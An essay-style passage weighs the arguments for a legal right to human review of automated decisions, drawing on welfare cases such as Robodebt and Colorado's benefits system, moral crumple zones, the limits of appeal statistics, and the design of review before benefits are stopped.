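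Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests the usual reasons for such a right against decisions by public authorities and finds that none justifies a general right. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would at least require sound training data and normal industry standards. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed to make decisions accurate or protect dignity, and wants the law to strengthen people's agency in other ways. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine purposes for putting a person into an automated process. Accuracy is only one of them, so a reviewer who does not improve accuracy may still be useful.

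### Being heard

The claimant whose benefit fell because a register showed a man living at her address says he is her lodger. The argument for giving her a human decision-maker is that a decision this serious should take account of what she says, which requires someone to understand her and respond, and that software cannot do this.

The claim about software is weaker now that an agency can use a language model to ask her who buys the food, follow up on her answer and pass the result to the program that calculates her benefit. If her answers can change the outcome, she has taken part in the decision in a practical sense, though without another person's attention.

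Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish two versions of the dignity argument. In the strong version, a human decision is more humane simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, the person matters because of what they do, such as supplying context or letting the claimant contest the result. The weaker version does not justify having a reviewer who does none of these things, and software that did them well would satisfy most of it.

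Huq's best objection to the strong version is that human decisions can be humiliating. A claimant may have to explain her sleeping arrangements to a powerful stranger who has ten minutes and dislikes her on sight, and some people would rather tell a machine. He adds that our wish for a human listener may be a habit our children will not share.

This is a good reason not to force a hearing on anyone, but a claimant who asks for one should not be refused on that ground, because she can judge for herself whether an interview would be degrading. Huq's other objection, about cost, is harder to answer. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check confused her record, until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that her case is troubling but argues that hearings also let some undeserving applicants persuade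 officials to approve them, and that spending the money on the software instead might prevent more errors.

If dignity matters apart from accuracy, however, the agency cannot decide how much to spend on it from an error count alone. Courts let defendants speak before sentencing without first checking that this makes sentences more accurate. But the agency's budget is limited, so the argument is stronger for holding hearings on serious decisions than on every decision.

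People seem to care who decides. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people thought a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data affected their opinion far more. Public approval is also weak evidence that anyone has been heard, because an agency could raise its perceived legitimacy by having a clerk sign letters that nobody has read.

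### Having someone answerable

When an agency stops someone's income, a person should have to defend the decision and risk consequences if it was indefensible. Software cannot be ashamed, disciplined or sued. If no person made the decision, an official can blame "the system", and the claimant has no one to hold responsible.

One objection to requiring a named reviewer is that the law already holds the controller responsible. A named reviewer may even weaken accountability by drawing attention away from the people who bought the software and chose its rules. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this effect to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

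One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had not recognised the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down, but her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself and take over within seconds, which people do badly.

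A clerk who approves 400 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours has just over a minute for each. If newspapers find a claimant whom the agency wrongly left without money, the agency can point to the clerk's signature and call it human error. The clerk takes the blame while the agency keeps using the software, and the manager who set the quota may never have to explain it.

This is a strong objection to nominal review, where the clerk carries responsibility without control, but not to review by someone who has both. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that a person with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that the law should distinguish between arrangements, since many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and should avoid making scapegoats of people.

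The person nearest to a failure does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer and its computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. A welfare agency could likewise investigate how the software, the rule and the workload contributed to an error before it disciplines anyone.

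Answerability gives only limited support to case-by-case review, because a senior official could take formal responsibility for the whole system, publish its error rate and risk dismissal if it breaks the law. For Robodebt, that would have been much more appropriate than holding a compliance officer responsible for each debt. A claimant still needs someone who can explain the decision in her case, but that person need not have approved it beforehand.

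### Mercy and exceptions to rules

Suppose a claimant has ten days to return a form, spends all ten in hospital, and loses her benefit. The software has applied the rule correctly, so an audit would record no error, and might even record one if a reviewer restored the benefit. This is the clearest case of a reviewer doing good that the detection rate does not measure.

Nobody can write a rule that foresees every situation, so somebody must be able to depart from a rule when it produces a result its writers would not have wanted. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more generally that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, and that those who would replace flawed humans with machines underestimate this.

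Huq replies that mercy is by definition something no one is entitled to, so it cannot be the basis of a right. He also warns that officials exercise discretion unevenly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

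He is correct that the claimant has no right to a favourable answer, but the law can give her a right to have somebody consider her request, as it does with applications for hardship payments. The evidence on sentencing is more worrying. An agency can limit the problem by writing common exceptions into the rule, so that every claimant with a hospital record gets an extension automatically. Reviewers would then handle only unforeseen circumstances and give written reasons that others can compare.

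This argument also depends on whether the reviewer has the power to make exceptions. A Dutch official who pitied a family could not waive the rule that made the family repay its whole childcare benefit. When the law allows no exceptions, claimants need the law to be changed. A private lender may choose to be generous but does not generally owe applicants mercy.

### A check on those who write the rules

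A government that relies on staff to enforce a harsh or unlawful rule needs hundreds of people to cooperate. Some will object, ask for legal advice, talk to a journalist or quietly look for a way around the rule. Software applies the rule to everyone from the first day. On this argument, human officials protect even people whose cases they do not handle.

Staff can also notice when software has changed the law by accident. In the 2000s, the programmers of Colorado's benefits system altered hundreds of rules while turning them into code. The system made staff record whether a homeless food-stamp claimant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required. Many caseworkers voiced dismay. Without caseworkers, the question might have gone unnoticed in an online form until claimants complained.

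Huq accepts that human decision-makers can slow the use of state power, keep the law open to change and limit how completely lawmakers control its application. But he thinks that courts, audits or other institutions could serve the same purposes, and that an individual right is an unreliable way to serve them because people may not use it.

The record of human officials supports his doubts. Australian staff applied income averaging by hand for a year before the Robodebt website took over, and hundreds of Dutch officials enforced an unjust recovery rule. An official who thinks claimants are lazy can also obstruct a generous new benefit as easily as a more sympathetic official can obstruct a cruel policy, even though voters chose the government that introduced the benefit.

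Individual challenges are more clearly useful here because, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes, they can expose a fault that affects many people. Suppose an expert charges 50,000 euros to examine an agency's code, and one claimant has lost 500 euros. The fee is wildly out of proportion to her case alone. But if the expert finds a fault that has cost 2,000 people 500 euros each, the fee comes to 25 euros a person, and the corrected code will protect later claimants at almost no extra cost. American courts, which weigh the value of an additional safeguard against its cost, can easily miss these wider benefits if they look at one claimant at a time.

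This benefit is not automatic, however. Robodebt claimants won at the tribunal, but the department kept averaging other people's income. The law should therefore require an agency that loses a challenge because of a general fault to find and correct the other affected cases. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which would mean claimants did not have to challenge an agency alone.

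In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions alongside audits and other controls on the whole system. Combining the two approaches is more convincing than choosing between them, as Huq tends to do. Auditors can find faults that claimants have not noticed, and a claimant may know something about her own life that no auditor would think to check.

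### How to read appeal figures

Most laws are meant to address these arguments at low cost by offering human review only to people who request it. Defenders point out that few people complain, while critics respond that many of those complaints succeed.

Decisions on Britain's disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, are standardised but not automated. Officials award points under a fixed scheme after an assessment. By the end of 2019, the Department for Work and Pensions had made more than four million of these decisions. Claimants had appealed against about 9 per cent, and tribunals had overturned about 5 per cent of all decisions. Both sides use these figures, since a minister can say that 95 per cent of decisions stood and a campaigner can say that claimants won more than half of their appeals.

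Neither figure is the error rate. The table shows two invented agencies with identical appeal statistics, assuming that the tribunal is always right.

| | Agency with few errors | Agency with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 700 | 4,000 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 700 | 700 |
| Success rate on appeal | 70% | 70% |
| Error rate among all refusals | 3.5% | 20% |
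| Wrong refusals left standing | 0 | 3,300 |

The appeals show only that at least 700 refusals were wrong and at least 300 were right. The other 19,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate might be anything from 3.5 to 98.5 per cent. Figures from real tribunals are even harder to interpret, because tribunals hear new evidence. An official may decide correctly on the file and still lose the appeal when the claimant brings a doctor's letter.

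People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, so the success rate of appeals tends to be higher than the error rate across all decisions. In Michigan, however, the appeal success rate was close to the error rate among fraud findings made by computer alone. Huq expects money, education and social class to affect who appeals as well, and some of the people with the strongest cases have none of these advantages. Most people sued over a debt in Los Angeles never respond, even to some claims with serious defects. Germany has only a rough official guess at how many people will complain about credit scores.

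### What makes review on request work

A wrong refusal is corrected only if the person learns of it, understands what to dispute, manages to apply for review and gets a competent reviewer. Suppose 80 per cent of wrongly refused claimants receive the letter, 60 per cent of those understand the reason, half of those apply, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors they see. The agency would then correct about 19 per cent of wrong refusals, or 768 out of 4,000. Perfect reviewers would raise that number only to 960, whereas letters that every recipient understood would raise it to 1,280.

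Giving people notice and reasons deserves at least as much attention as providing a reviewer. Michigan sent its fraud questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people no longer checked. Colorado's system produced 11,000 demands for repayment of overpaid benefits that did not tell people what to do. It also kept no record of which facts and rules had led to a decision, so even a willing caseworker could not reconstruct how it was made. A useful letter would state the fact that decided the case, such as "our records show that you live with a partner", and explain how to dispute it.

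The agency should have a shorter deadline than the claimant. Two weeks, the limit for platforms to answer workers, is reasonable for the agency's reply, but a claimant who has to get payslips from a former employer needs longer. Whenever money paid later cannot repair the harm, it is important to suspend the harm until the reviewer has decided. Suspension also removes the agency's incentive to be slow.

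The reviewer should not be the person who made or approved the original decision, because most people dislike finding their own mistakes. If software made the decision, the reviewer should at least be independent of the team that runs it, and should hear the claimant's account before looking at the software's output.

Otherwise the review can become nominal too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign each ruling, but one who disagreed with the draft would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, so a claimant might speak at length at a hearing without any person really considering what they said.

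### A refused credit card and a stopped benefit

Suppose a bank's software refuses a man a credit card. He may have to postpone a purchase, but he can apply to another bank that afternoon. The bank owes him reasons and an honest review if he asks for one. None of the arguments in this section seems strong enough to require an officer to read his application before the refusal. He loses little if the bank hears him a week later, the bank is answerable as a company, and it has no duty to make an exception for him. Suspending the refusal until the review would mean lending him money before anyone had decided whether he could repay it.

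The applicant is less free to go elsewhere if the bank refused him because his credit record contains somebody else's debt. Other banks may use the same record and refuse him for the same reason. The review then has to extend to the credit agency and correct the record, or he will have to prove the same error to every bank.

Suppose the software stops a woman's subsistence benefit of 900 euros a month because it has classified her lodger as her partner. No other agency will pay her. Even if a reviewer restores the money three months later, she may already have lost her flat. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments.

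Continuing payments during a review costs the agency money. If 1,000 people contest a stop in payments, each review takes two weeks, and 600 of the stops prove correct, the agency pays those 600 people about 420 euros each, or 252,000 euros in all, some of which it may recover. The other 400 keep the money they live on. That seems worth the cost, particularly as the agency can lower it by deciding faster.

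Payment pending review does not help people who never ask for a review, who may include those who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter. For this decision, the agency should have a member of staff contact the claimant and hear her before the money stops, even if its tests suggest that reviewers correct no more errors than they add. She cannot take her claim elsewhere, the state is using its power over her when she is especially vulnerable, and a circumstance nobody foresaw could lead to her losing her home. At an hour each, 5,000 such conversations a year would occupy about three full-time staff.

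An agency might offer quicker payment to claimants who agree in advance to give up the hearing. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes such bargains for vulnerable people, even when someone calculates that they would be better off. That is persuasive here because a person who needs money for food is likely to accept whatever terms the agency sets. But the agency need not hold a hearing when there is nothing to discuss, as when a claimant has written to say that she has found a job and wants the payments to end.
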